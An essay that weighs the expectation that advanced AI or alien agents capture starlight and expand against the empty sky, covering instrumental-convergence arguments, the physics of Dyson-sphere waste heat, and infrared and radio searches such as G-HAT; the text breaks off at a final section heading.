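# What the absence of visible alien megastructures says about whether advanced agents expand

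## The claim that advanced agents expand and the empty sky that seems to contradict it

Many predictions about advanced artificial intelligence assume that a capable enough agent, almost whatever its goals, will try to gather energy and matter on the largest scale it can. Beyond a single planet, most of the usable energy is starlight, so such an agent should eventually surround its star with collectors and then move on to other stars. The same reasoning applies to agents that originate elsewhere. If older civilizations became agents of this kind, or built them, some stars and perhaps whole galaxies should look unusual, mainly because captured starlight ends up as heat that the civilization has to radiate away. Astronomers have searched infrared surveys for that heat since the 1980s and have not yet confirmed a case.

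The collectors are usually called Dyson spheres. The term covers any structure, or swarm of separate structures, that intercepts a large share of a star's light. "Megastructure" is a looser term for anything artificial on the scale of planets or stars. How far the apparent absence of megastructures counts against the assumption about resources depends on several things that nobody knows well, above all how often civilizations arise.

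### From almost any goal to the stars

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007) is the best-known early statement of the assumption. Later work usually cites it as 2008, the year it appeared in a conference volume. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include resource acquisition, self-improvement and self-protection.

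A later restatement, Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), illustrates the point with a robot that values only winning chess games. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for coaching, so it has a reason to acquire both even though nobody programmed it to be greedy. Most resources are in space, so such systems also have a reason to explore it, and to do so quickly, because whoever arrives first can keep others out.

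The philosopher Nick Bostrom split the argument into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that intelligence and final goals (the things an agent wants for their own sake) can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine might care only about the digits of pi. The second, the convergence thesis, is that sufficiently capable agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means, because those means help with nearly any goal. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He kept the list in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

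The last two items extend the argument to space. "Technological perfection" is Bostrom's term for finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values. An agent with no serious rivals would have reason to perfect the tools for reshaping the world, probably including von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. Resources then take very little effort to obtain. A single successful probe could eventually give the agent access to a large part of the observable universe if nobody else lives there, so the extra matter and energy would need to be worth only a little to justify launching it.

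Bostrom applies the same argument to modest goals. An agent that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for it, or computers to plan its use. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck its count, though each check would be worth less than the last. The argument also covers impatient agents, because an agent that discounts distant gains discounts the resources needed to launch another distant probe by the same factor. On this account, the likely result is a sphere of infrastructure that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the expansion of the universe puts the remaining galaxies out of reach.

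The paperclip case depends heavily on Bostrom's condition that the extra checking has no relevant downside. When an agent can nearly complete its goal, the value of one more star falls towards zero, and any fixed downside, such as the risk that distant probes turn into rivals, would eventually outweigh it. Bostrom adds that agents that can't build probes with few resources may find expansion isn't worthwhile, that latecomers may find everything taken, and that an agent that suspects powerful rivals exist faces strategic questions he doesn't think anyone fully understands.

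So how strong is the claim? The literature slides around on this. Bostrom introduces his thesis as a matter of what "almost any intelligent agent" would pursue, and a few lines later his formal statement settles for "many". The transcript of a talk, Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), opens with "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system", though the subject there is the architecture on which such systems converge. Three versions need keeping apart:

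- Some advanced agents expand.
- Most advanced agents expand.
- Almost all of them do, unless something stops them.

The last version is the expansion claim, that almost any advanced agent captures most of the starlight within reach and spreads to other stars. This goes well beyond the convergence thesis, since an agent can have a reason to want more energy without going so far as to enclose a star. Even the convergence thesis is disputed. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper on Bostrom's list, denies that an agent with randomly selected desires is more likely than not to promote resource acquisition, and the formal theorems on power-seeking also have critics.

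The strong version also depends on how often the exception "unless something stops them" applies. Bostrom himself suggests that an unrivalled agent might leave a technology undeveloped because its values forbid it, it has made a binding promise, it fears its own instability, or it steeply discounts the future. If such reasons are common, the strong version is effectively the middle or weak one and no longer makes a definite prediction about the sky.

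### The absent neighbours

The puzzle of the empty sky is older than the argument about AI. Over lunch in the summer of 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York where everybody was, meaning visitors from other stars. Jones collected the three companions' accounts in *Where Is Everybody?*.

Hart (1975) made this a proper argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. He starts from what he calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, and sorts the possible explanations into four groups. Three of the four are that interstellar travel is infeasible, that nobody has had time to get here, and that visitors came and went. Against the first, he argues that a nuclear-powered ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need to carry only about nine times its own mass in fuel. Against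 the second, he argues that a frontier advancing at that speed would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, while the Galaxy is about ten billion years old. The third would require every visitor to have declined to stay.

The remaining possibility is that aliens could come but choose not to. Hart says a taste for spiritual contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of one planet stayed home in 600,000 BC, but the explanation would also have to hold in every later millennium and for every other species in the Galaxy. He finds that much uniformity implausible and concludes that humans are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call the assumption of such uniformity the "monocultural fallacy". They add that even a single species living around many stars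 could not keep one culture, because messages between the stars take too long.

Hart's reply works well against explanations based on aliens' tastes or politics, but less well against a reason that would apply to all of them, such as expansion using more resources than it yields. The reply also fits awkwardly with the convergence thesis, because Hart relies on aliens differing enough that some always make the trip, whereas Bostrom relies on capable agents choosing similar means. If enclosing stars were a poor means to most ends, the same convergence would keep all capable agents from doing it, and it would not be a fallacy to say so.

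Fact A concerns one planet, but in 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson had already proposed a way to look much further. His paper *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation* argues that any aliens astronomers might observe have probably existed for millions of years, long enough for their population to reach the limits set by available matter and energy. In a system like the Sun's, those limits are the mass of Jupiter and the star's whole output. Growth of one percent a year multiplies an economy by a trillion in about 3,000 years. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years, and the material would make a shell two or three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. From outside, the shell would be a dark object at 200 to 300 kelvin, glowing in the infrared at wavelengths around 10 microns. Dyson's claim also grows stronger as the paper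 goes on. He first offers only a possible picture of events elsewhere, but by the end he expects "any intelligent species" to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrializing.

Four years later the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed the scale that people still use for such civilizations. Centauri Dreams' *What Kardashev Really Said* (2014) gives his original figures, converted here to watts. A Type I civilization uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, roughly what humanity used at the time. Type II is at the level of a star, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III is at the level of a galaxy, 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Kardashev defined Type II as a civilization "capable of harnessing" its star's energy, and as Centauri Dreams points out, that leaves it unclear whether the civilization does so. In current use, Types II and III usually mean civilizations that consume about the full output of a star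 or a galaxy. This difference matters to telescope searches because unused capability gives off no heat. The expansion claim amounts to saying that civilizations nearly always use the energy they are capable of harnessing.

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) lists nine steps from dead matter to visible colonization: the right kind of star system, self-reproducing molecules, simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and a "colonization explosion". Apparently, none of the billion trillion stars whose past we can observe has gone through all nine. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps almost never succeed. In standard biological accounts, the early steps seem fairly easy, while optimists about technology think the last one is fairly likely. They can't all be right, and if the early steps were easy, humanity's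 prospects of expanding are poor.

Hanson suspects that most of the filter lies in biology. His rough estimate includes eleven hurdles. If about one candidate in a hundred passes each hurdle, only one in 10²² passes all eleven, which is enough to explain why the visible universe looks empty without appealing to alien psychology.

His reason for expecting expansion also differs from Bostrom's. Where groups compete, the few that spread and reproduce come to outnumber the many that stay at home, whatever most groups prefer. This argument requires variation and competition, while Bostrom's is clearest for a single agent with no competitors. An empty sky might therefore discredit one argument for expansion but not the other.

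### What has to give

Laid out in steps, the case against the expansion claim runs:

1. Almost any civilization that becomes able to do so captures most of the starlight within reach and spreads to other stars.
2. Civilizations reached that stage early enough, and near enough, for the evidence to have arrived by now. (Light from a galaxy 100 million light-years away shows it as it was 100 million years ago.)
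3. Expansion on that scale changes how a star or galaxy looks from a distance.
4. Astronomers have examined enough stars and galaxies, with good enough instruments, to notice the change.

If all four premises held, astronomers should have found something by now. They haven't, so at least one premise is false. Logic alone doesn't show which, so the choice of which one to reject depends on how credible each was beforehand.

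Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose someone gives premise 1, the expansion claim, a 50 percent chance and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that premises 3 and 4 are both true. Suppose they also treat the premises as independent and assume that a search always finds nothing if any premise fails. If they think premise 2 is 90 percent likely, the empty sky should lower their confidence in the expansion claim to about 16 percent. If they think premise 2 is only 10 percent likely, the same empty sky should lower it to about 48 percent.

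Wright and colleagues reach a similar set of alternatives by treating every galaxy as a separate run of Hart's experiment. If spacefaring life fills a galaxy quickly once it starts, then each galaxy should be either empty or full, and the full ones should be detectable. If a thorough search finds none, they say, then either galaxy-spanning civilizations are universally undetectable, perhaps because they use too little energy, or Hart's reasoning contains a fundamental flaw, or spacefaring life is so rare that it is effectively unique to Earth. Undetectability corresponds to a failure of premise 3 or 4, and rarity to a failure of premise 2. Only a flaw in Hart's reasoning directly threatens the claim that advanced agents expand, and even that flaw might be about engineering, if crossing between stars is harder than Hart supposed.

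Two quantities help separate these possibilities. The appearance rate is how often civilizations at humanity's present stage arise, per galaxy or per volume of space and time. The expansion probability, *q*, is the chance that one such civilization goes on to expand on a large scale. If *N* civilizations have reached humanity's stage in the region that astronomers can check, and their fates are independent, the chance that none of them expanded is (1 − *q*)ᴺ. With ten civilizations and *q* at one half, that chance is about one in a thousand. With 10,000 civilizations, a number Hart uses, and *q* at only one in a thousand, it is less than one in 20,000. If no civilizations have reached that stage, an empty sky is certain whatever *q* is. The empty sky is therefore evidence against even the weak claim that some agents expand if many civilizations have arisen, but it is compatible with the strong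 claim if none have.

A low *q* would not settle the matter either, because *q* is the probability that a civilization survives long enough to expand multiplied by the probability that a survivor chooses to. The convergence thesis is about the second probability. If *q* were one in a million because nearly every civilization destroys itself before it can expand, every survivor could still fill its galaxy, as the expansion claim predicts.

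## The physics of waste heat: why captured starlight should be visible

The case against the expansion claim depends on the premise that large-scale energy use changes how a star or galaxy looks from far away. Of the four premises, this one has the firmest support, because it rests mostly on thermodynamics and only a little on guesses about aliens. It could still fail if a civilization ran on starlight but gave off less heat than expected, or gave it off at wavelengths that few telescopes cover. How serious this objection is depends on what a civilization would have to give up to do either.

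### Why used energy has to go somewhere

Energy remains after it is used, but it becomes less able to do useful work. A motor turns electricity into motion, friction turns the motion into heat, and a computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat directly. Physicists track this loss with entropy, roughly a measure of how spread out energy is, which can grow but never shrink overall. Light from the surface of a Sun-like star, at about 5,800 kelvin, carries little entropy per joule. The same energy radiated at room temperature carries nearly 20 times as much, and this difference lets a civilization do useful work with starlight.

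A structure in space has no surrounding air or water to carry heat away, so it can lose heat only by radiating it. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, therefore treats any long-lived sphere as being in a steady state, with as much energy leaving as arriving.

Even a very efficient sphere would glow. Around a Sun-like star, ideal machines at Earth's distance could turn about 93 percent of the starlight into work, with the other 7 percent escaping as heat. If the machines do their work inside the sphere, say by running computers or growing food, that 93 percent turns into heat as well, and the sphere radiates as much energy as it absorbs. It would give off less heat only if some of the energy left in another form, for instance as a radio beam.

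### Temperature and wavelength

Suppose a complete shell of radius R surrounds a star that puts out L watts. A black surface at temperature T radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ, the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The shell's outer surface covers 4πR² square metres. (Its inner surface radiates too, but that light just lands on the star or elsewhere on the shell.) Output has to equal input, so:

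L = 4πR²σT⁴, and therefore T = (L / (4πσR²))^(1/4)

For the Sun, L is 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts. At 1 astronomical unit (AU), the distance from the Earth to the Sun, each square metre of shell receives 1,361 watts and must be at 394 K to radiate them away. The temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of the radius, so a shell four times as wide is half as hot. The shell glows most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,898 microns divided by its temperature in kelvin.

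| Temperature | Radius around the Sun | Area (1 AU shell = 1) | Strongest wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.15 AU | 0.02 | 2.9 microns |
| 394 K | 1 AU | 1 | 7.4 microns |
| 300 K | 1.7 AU | 3 | 9.7 microns |
| 100 K | 15 AU | 240 | 29 microns |
| 30 K | 170 AU | 30,000 | 97 microns |

All of these are infrared wavelengths. The main survey for this purpose comes from WISE, a NASA space telescope launched in 2009 that mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns. Those bands are well suited to detecting shells at a few hundred kelvin. A 30 K shell gives off as much power, but less than a millionth of it at wavelengths shorter than 22 microns.

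The first paper from G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), the search project of Wright and colleagues, pairs a radius of 1 AU with a temperature of 255 K. That doesn't fit a closed shell that radiates outward, because at 255 K a shell of that size would radiate only 18 percent of the Sun's output. It would need a radius of 2.4 AU to radiate all of it. A temperature of 255 K matches the Earth's as seen from space, but the Earth catches sunlight on a disc and radiates from its whole surface, which has four times the area. A later review by Wright (2020) gives about 390 K for a shell at 1 AU. The error doesn't harm the search, since at either temperature the glow is strongest between WISE's shortest and longest wavelengths.

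Dimmer stars need smaller shells. *Dyson spheres on H–R diagram* (Amiri 2026) applies the same formula to red dwarfs and white dwarfs. Its figures imply that a 300 K shell around a red dwarf with 0.6 percent of the Sun's output would have a radius of only 0.14 AU and less than a hundredth of the area of a 300 K shell around the Sun.

### A budget for partial spheres

A real civilization might capture only some of its star's light, or have other sources of power. The second G-HAT paper, also by Wright and colleagues, accounts for this with five quantities whose symbols spell AGENT: alpha, gamma, epsilon, nu and T. The first four are expressed as fractions of the available starlight, which is the sunlight reaching the planet for a civilization like humanity, or the star's whole output for a larger one.

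| Symbol | Meaning | Humanity | Invented civilization around a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | Starlight absorbed | about 10⁻⁷ | 0.30 |
| ε | Energy from other sources | about 10⁻⁴ | 0.05 |
| γ | Waste heat | about 10⁻⁴ | 0.33 |
| ν | Energy disposed of in other ways | negligible | 0.02 |
| T (waste) | Temperature of the waste heat | about 285 K | 300 K |

The energy a civilization takes in or generates must equal the energy it gives off, so α + ε = γ + ν. The hypothetical civilization takes in 0.35 of its star's output and beams away 0.02, which leaves 0.33 to radiate as heat. If its star were the Sun, that heat would amount to 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, and radiating it at 300 K would require a surface about as large as a sphere with a radius of 1 AU. By comparison, humanity's heat makes the Earth's infrared glow about 0.01 percent brighter.

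The reprocessed fraction, γ, is a much better thing to search for than missing starlight. A galaxy that loses 15 percent of its visible light looks ordinary. But stars emit very little at 22 microns, so if that 15 percent comes back out as heat at 255 K, the galaxy becomes about 135 times as bright at that wavelength as its stars alone would make it. (The paper's shortcut formula gives nearly 600, but it holds only at much longer wavelengths than WISE covers.)

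Hotter structures stand out less. If a swarm reprocesses 1 percent of a Sun-like star's light at 300 K, the star looks 22 times brighter at 22 microns, compared with about 2.4 times brighter if the swarm is at 1,000 K. Hot swarms are worth considering because, according to Wright's 2023 paper, collectors do best very close to the star when building material is scarce. The stronger light there more than makes up for the lower efficiency.

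### Escapes that physics closes

Ordinary storage would fill up much too fast for a civilization to keep the energy it captures. Wright and colleagues put the chemical energy of all the Sun's planets at roughly 10³⁶ joules, or about 80 years of sunlight. Stored as heat, the Sun's output would warm a body of Jupiter's mass by more than a kelvin a day. Lifting matter against gravity also stores energy, but Dyson estimated that taking Jupiter apart would use only 800 years of sunlight.

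A civilization could also store its entropy instead of radiating it into space. *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) makes this point in response to a proposal that aliens are lying dormant until the universe gets colder and computing takes less energy. Today's universe has many systems that are out of equilibrium, such as hot and cold bodies that haven't reached the same temperature, and these can absorb entropy until they reach their maximum. A civilization using these reserves might compute for a long time while giving off little heat. This wouldn't hide a Dyson sphere, because the star keeps delivering energy that the sphere has to get rid of.

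Recycling heat doesn't reduce the total that must be radiated either. In Robert Bradbury's "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested computers around a star, the outer shells would run on the waste heat of the inner ones, but the outermost shell would still radiate everything the star puts out, at a lower temperature. A shell that cools only by radiating can't get colder than its surroundings, which are about 4 K in the Sun's part of the Galaxy and 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, in the emptiest places. To blend into that background, a sphere would have to refrigerate itself and get rid of the star's output in some other form.

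Switching to a power source other than starlight makes a civilization easier to see, because that power, ε, adds to the waste heat. On Wright and colleagues' assumptions, feeding a star to a rotating black hole and extracting 40 percent of the star's mass as energy would release about 400 times as much energy as the star would have given off in its lifetime. (The paper gives 40,000 because of an arithmetic error.) A civilization that did this could escape a search for dimmed stars by leaving its starlight alone, but its waste heat would be much brighter than its stars.

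### Escapes that stay open at a price

**Cold radiators.** The area needed to shed a given amount of heat goes as 1/T⁴, so cooling the outer surface from 300 K to 30 K takes 10,000 times the area. The material isn't necessarily lacking. Jupiter's mass, spread over a 170 AU shell at the density of water, would make a layer about a quarter of a millimetre thick. But the gain in usable energy is small, since the ideal efficiency rises only from about 95 to 99.5 percent. In general, Wright finds that halving the unused energy takes 16 times the mass. (Cold also makes computing cheaper, which might change the calculation for some agents.)

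Sunlight also limits how thin a shell can be. Below about 0.8 grams per square metre, the Sun's light pushes a sheet outward harder than its gravity pulls the sheet in. At that limit, which is comparable to the thinnest gold leaf, a shell with Jupiter's mass would have a radius of about 3,000 AU and a temperature of about 7 K. Wright's review gives 30 AU and 71 K for the same case, but those numbers don't follow from the stated mass and thickness. Physics therefore allows colder spheres than the review suggests, if anyone could make something useful out of such thin material.

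Most starlight in a galaxy comes from stars brighter than the Sun, which increases the material needed to capture it. In *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, Lacki (2016) calculates that a sphere of habitats around a red giant, with walls as heavy as a building's, could need about as much mass as the star. As an alternative, Lacki proposes filling a whole galaxy with microscopic antennas, which would absorb its light and re-emit it at just above 2.7 K. The galaxy would still be visible as a bright source of microwaves, and Lacki found no such object in the catalogue of Planck, a satellite that mapped the microwave background.

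*Sunscreen* (2018), a study of how partly shrouded galaxies would look, notes that searches have concentrated on mid-infrared heat from material at around 300 K and microwaves from material at around 3 K. A shell would probably be best hidden at a temperature between these. At 30 K, for example, it would be too cold for WISE to detect and easy to mistake for natural dust clouds, which typically glow at 15 to 50 K.

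If work leaves the sphere as beams or matter, less heat remains to radiate. In Wright's ideal case, the sphere's temperature is T = T\*(R\*/R)^(2/3), where R is its radius and T\* and R\* are the star's temperature and radius. A 1 AU sphere around the Sun would have a temperature of 160 K and radiate only 2.8 percent of the Sun's output as heat. The other 97 percent could leave as laser light or radio waves, which nobody outside the beam would see. Each further tenfold cut in heat would require 1,000 times the radiating area.

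The energy could also be converted into matter, such as antimatter fuel. Storage space is no obstacle, because a billion years of the Sun's output has a mass of only about 22 Earths. Real machines would be less efficient than the ideal and would give off more heat. The bigger drawback is that energy beamed away does no further work at home, and antimatter fuel gives off heat when it is used. Both methods therefore suit a civilization that exports or hoards its energy, but one that uses the energy for computing or manufacturing still has to radiate the heat.

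A large black hole is extremely cold and can absorb heat without re-emitting it. Wright's review lists black holes among the special cases it leaves out, but a rough calculation shows the difficulty. Mirrors cannot make 300 K heat more intense than it is at the emitting surface, so the hole must be about as large a target as the shell it replaces. To absorb the Sun's whole output, it would need about 33 million times the Sun's mass, or roughly eight times that of the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Pumping the heat to a higher temperature first would allow a smaller hole, but the pumps would use some of the starlight. Carrying the heat into the hole with warm hydrogen instead would take more than an Earth's mass of hydrogen every day.

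Wright and colleagues also consider machinery that sheds heat as neutrinos, which pass through almost everything, or that dumps it into dark matter or dark energy. Known physics doesn't rule out neutrino radiators, but it makes them look very hard to build. A body that emits a kind of particle well also absorbs it well, so a good neutrino radiator would have to be good at stopping neutrinos. The paper's estimate is that matter would need to be as dense as a neutron star to stop such weakly interacting particles within about a metre. Nobody knows enough about dark matter or dark energy to estimate what using them would require.

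These methods would completely defeat the searches only if nearly every large civilization used one of them, because a single ordinary sphere would still glow. Such widespread use seems unlikely for giant black holes but is easier to imagine for cold shells, if the benefits of running cold justify the resources required. An agent that finds every method too resource-intensive could still stay dim by using only a little of its star's light, but then it wouldn't be doing what the expansion claim predicts.

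## Surveys of galaxies: what G-HAT and similar searches rule out

One brightness measurement of a galaxy covers billions of stars at once, so surveying galaxies is a quick way to test the expansion claim. In the third G-HAT paper (2015), Roger Griffith, Wright and colleagues decide where to look using Hart's reasoning that galaxies should be either empty or full. Other galaxies are the best place to search if Hart was right. If he was wrong, the Milky Way might contain many civilizations that each enclosed a star but never filled the Galaxy, and searching nearby stars would work better.

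The paper also argues that any civilization able to build a Dyson sphere could probably travel between stars. Humanity would need about 10¹⁷ times its present area of solar panels to enclose the Sun, but its farthest probes would need to go only a few thousand times farther than they have so far to reach the nearest star. Panel area and distance aren't directly comparable, and a probe is much easier to send than a colony. Still, the gap is so wide that if a civilization encloses its own star but never leaves it, the reason probably isn't a lack of engineering skill.

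### How G-HAT picked its galaxies

The team started from the WISE catalogue and kept only objects that look wider than a point. Dusty stars and very distant galaxies can be mistaken for waste heat, but they usually look like points, so this removed most of them. The remaining work was mainly cleaning the data.

| Step | Catalogue entries left |
|---|---|
| Keep extended objects at 12 microns, at least 10 degrees from the Milky Way's plane | 202,851 |
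| Drop probable camera artefacts | 132,651 |
| Drop the Milky Way's central bulge and crowded fields near Orion and the Large Magellanic Cloud | 97,491 |
| Drop objects with the colours of ordinary stars | 75,846 |
| Check images by eye; drop artefacts, nebulae and duplicates | 31,597 |
| Keep objects that might reprocess at least 25% of their starlight | 3,145 |
| Drop obvious contaminants | 2,779 |
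| Keep truly extended objects that still reach 25% with the best brightness measurement | 563 |

Some of the 563 objects aren't galaxies. The reddest include planetary nebulae (gas thrown off by dying stars), young stars and a pair of comets.

To estimate the reprocessed fraction, the team fitted each object's four WISE brightnesses with a model that combines the light of an old, nearly dust-free elliptical galaxy with waste heat at a single temperature. Most real galaxies contain more dust than that, and the model counts the extra dust's glow as waste heat, so the estimates are upper limits. No galaxy came out above 85 percent, and 50 came out above 50 percent. The highest was NGC 4355, a well-studied galaxy with a dusty and very active centre. Arp 220, a nearby galaxy famous for its burst of star formation, came third.

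These percentages assume that the civilization runs on captured starlight. If it captured no starlight and used another power source, the 85 percent ceiling would correspond to an energy supply 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight, and the 50 percent ceiling to a supply equal to it.

The search covered about 100,000 galaxies, meaning those that would have reached the final list if they had been full of waste heat. The team estimated this number by counting galaxies whose starlight covers enough sky for WISE to resolve them. Two versions of the count gave 111,617 and 104,039, which the paper rounds to 100,000. The figures 563 and 31,597 are not the number of galaxies searched, because the cut that removed stars also removed many ellipticals.

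### Why dust looks like waste heat

Wright and colleagues call their result a "zeroth-order" upper limit because they had not shown in detail that the heat from the 50 brightest cases was natural, and their count of galaxies was approximate. A rigorous limit would need a model of the stars, dust and central black hole in each galaxy.

Dust is the main obstacle because, like a Dyson sphere, it absorbs starlight and re-emits the energy as infrared. Near young stars or an active black hole, it can be as warm as a habitable planet. Spiral galaxies therefore already glow at 22 microns, and comparing waste heat with starlight alone makes the signal look easier to spot than it is. According to *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (Chen and Garrett, 2021), light around 22 microns normally carries 3 to 6 percent of a star-forming galaxy's output. If a civilization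 captured all the starlight, this would rise to between 10 and 70 percent, depending on the temperature of the waste heat. The galaxy would become 1.7 to 23 times as bright at 22 microns, and an increase at the low end of that range is easy to miss.

In the fifth G-HAT paper (2026), Olivia Curtis, Wright and colleagues added simulated waste heat to measurements of 129 real galaxies. Even when they simulated the capture of half the starlight, the altered galaxies' WISE colours overlapped with those of naturally dusty galaxies.

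Other measurements can distinguish dust from large solid collectors. Dust blocks blue light more than red, so it reddens the starlight that gets through, while a collector dims every colour equally. Warm dust also tends to accompany young stars, which make a galaxy bright at radio wavelengths.

### Looking for missing starlight

A heavily settled galaxy should also be unusually dim, and astronomers can test this without detecting waste heat. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed depends on its mass and is closely correlated with its brightness, a pattern called the Tully–Fisher relation. Enclosing the stars would reduce the galaxy's light but not its mass or rotation speed, so it would look too faint for its speed. In 1999 the astrophysicist James Annis looked for galaxies at least four times fainter than expected. He found none among 57 spirals or, using a similar test, among 106 ellipticals.

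Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues repeated the test on 1,359 disk galaxies in *Extragalactic SETI* (2015). Their catalogue had 4,861, but many of the distances in it were calculated by assuming that the galaxy obeys the Tully–Fisher relation, which would hide any galaxy too faint for that relation. They therefore kept only galaxies in groups, where the neighbours help to determine the distance. Eleven of these looked too faint, but four belong to groups whose estimated distances are clearly wrong, and a fifth has a physically impossible catalogue entry. None of the eleven has a shape or an infrared glow that makes it a strong candidate.

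If all eleven are natural, the paper's upper limit on the share of disk galaxies that are settled is about one in 400. If all eleven count as possible hosts, the limit is about 3 percent. Both limits are based on about 400 galaxies rather than 1,359 because a galaxy that had lost most of its light might never have entered the catalogue. Only about 400 of the galaxies would still have been included after losing 75 percent of their light, about 120 after losing 90 percent, and none after losing 99 percent.

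The test covers a fairly narrow range, but within that range it works at any waste heat temperature. It would also detect civilizations that beamed their energy away or stored it as antimatter, since the starlight would still be missing. However, a civilization would have to enclose nearly every kind of star to be detected. Zackrisson and colleagues estimate that giants and other evolved stars supply more than half the light at the wavelength they used, so enclosing every Sun-like star but no giants wouldn't make a galaxy four times fainter. This limitation matters because giants take the most material to enclose.

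### Using radio to recognize dust

Massive young stars heat the dust around them, which then emits infrared light, and when these stars explode they produce fast electrons that emit radio waves. Galaxies that are brighter in infrared are therefore usually brighter in radio too. Waste heat would raise a galaxy's infrared brightness much more than its radio brightness.

Garrett (2015), in *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample*, used this correlation to check 92 galaxies from the G-HAT catalogue that might be reprocessing more than a quarter of their starlight. Most followed the usual relation, though for a given radio brightness they were about three times as bright in the mid-infrared as a comparison group of 124 ordinary galaxies. Nine stood out further, but at least three of those have good natural explanations, such as a black hole buried in dust or a burst of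 star formation so recent that its radio emission has not yet built up.

Garrett concludes that Type III civilizations are very rare or absent in the local universe. The data support this for galaxies in which waste heat dominates the infrared light, but less well for those in which it is mixed with ordinary emission. The infrared-to-radio ratio in the sample typically varies by a factor of about 2.6 either way, so a civilization that doubled a galaxy's mid-infrared light could stay within the normal scatter.

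A larger search by Chen and Garrett covered 16,367 sources that both WISE and the LOFAR radio telescope had detected, mostly galaxies within about 2.5 billion light-years. They looked for sources roughly ten times too bright in the infrared for their radio emission and found 21. Nine of these were also extremely red, and four of the nine were unusually faint in visible light. Earlier observers had classified one of the four as an active galaxy and another as a galaxy with strong emission lines. The other two had hardly been studied, and Chen and Garrett recommend observing them again.

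These two remaining candidates are weak evidence for anything artificial, since the extremes of a sample this large will always include a few odd objects, and dust would explain both their colour and their faintness. The search also included only galaxies bright enough for LOFAR to detect. This favours galaxies with many young stars or an active black hole and tends to leave out quiet ellipticals, where waste heat would be easiest to notice.

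Radio surveys can also test whether galaxies are full of transmitters. In *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, Lacki (2025) compares the number of radio sources at each brightness with the number expected if some galaxies contained large populations of broadcasters. He concludes that fewer than about one large galaxy in a million can be broadcasting at the Type III level. This constrains one way a galaxy could avoid giving off heat, which is to dispose of its energy as radio beams. If the beams went in all directions, some would point towards Earth. The limit doesn't apply to laser beams, or to civilizations that use their energy at home and don't broadcast.

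### Newer waste heat limits

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, avoid modelling dust altogether. For each of 19,617 nearby galaxies, they treat everything WISE recorded at 12 or 22 microns, plus a margin for error, as possible waste heat. The typical ceiling at 300 K is about 500 million times the Sun's output, or 1.8 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. (For a smaller galaxy, the same ceiling would be a larger share.)

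Their main conclusion is that at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 has 300 K waste heat equal to 21 percent or more of the Milky Way's starlight. The method doesn't support this, because it counts only galaxies whose upper limit on waste heat is below that level. A galaxy with more waste heat would have a higher limit and be left out of the count, so finding none was guaranteed.

The ceilings show that about 95 percent of the sample is below the mark. This method can't rule out that the other 5 percent, nearly 1,000 galaxies, are above it, although dust more likely explains their high ceilings. A limit based on all 19,617 galaxies holds only for waste heat above 48 billion Suns, which is the highest ceiling in the sample and about 1.6 times the Milky Way's total output.

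Before searching, Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies with the colours of starbursts or active black holes, but real hosts might have those colours too. They say that putting these galaxies back hardly changes the limit. But if those galaxies were hosts, the number of detections would no longer be zero.

The fifth G-HAT paper does the modelling that the third called for, though on far fewer galaxies. Wright and colleagues fitted 24 measurements per galaxy, from ultraviolet to 24 microns, with a model that includes stars, dust, a central black hole and an optional swarm of collectors. Ultraviolet and visible light show how many young stars there are and how much dust lies in front of them, so they can be used to predict how much infrared the dust should emit. The model also has to balance energy, so a swarm that adds infrared must remove a matching amount of starlight.

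The team tested the method by adding swarms of 11 different sizes, including zero, to the data for all 129 galaxies. In ellipticals, it detected about half of the swarms that captured 4 to 5 percent of the starlight. In star-forming spirals, the figure was about 20 percent of the starlight. None of the real galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light. After allowing for swarms the method would have missed, the team concluded that fewer than 2.6 percent of galaxies can have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

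The method still has trouble with M77, a bright galaxy with a black hole hidden behind dust. When the team included a swarm in the model, nearly all the infrared light otherwise attributed to the black hole was attributed to the swarm, and the statistical test didn't favour either explanation. The team proposes leaving out the centres of such galaxies and fitting only the outer parts. It considers the outskirts of quiet galaxies, with little dust and no black hole, the best places to search.

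### From zero detections to an upper limit

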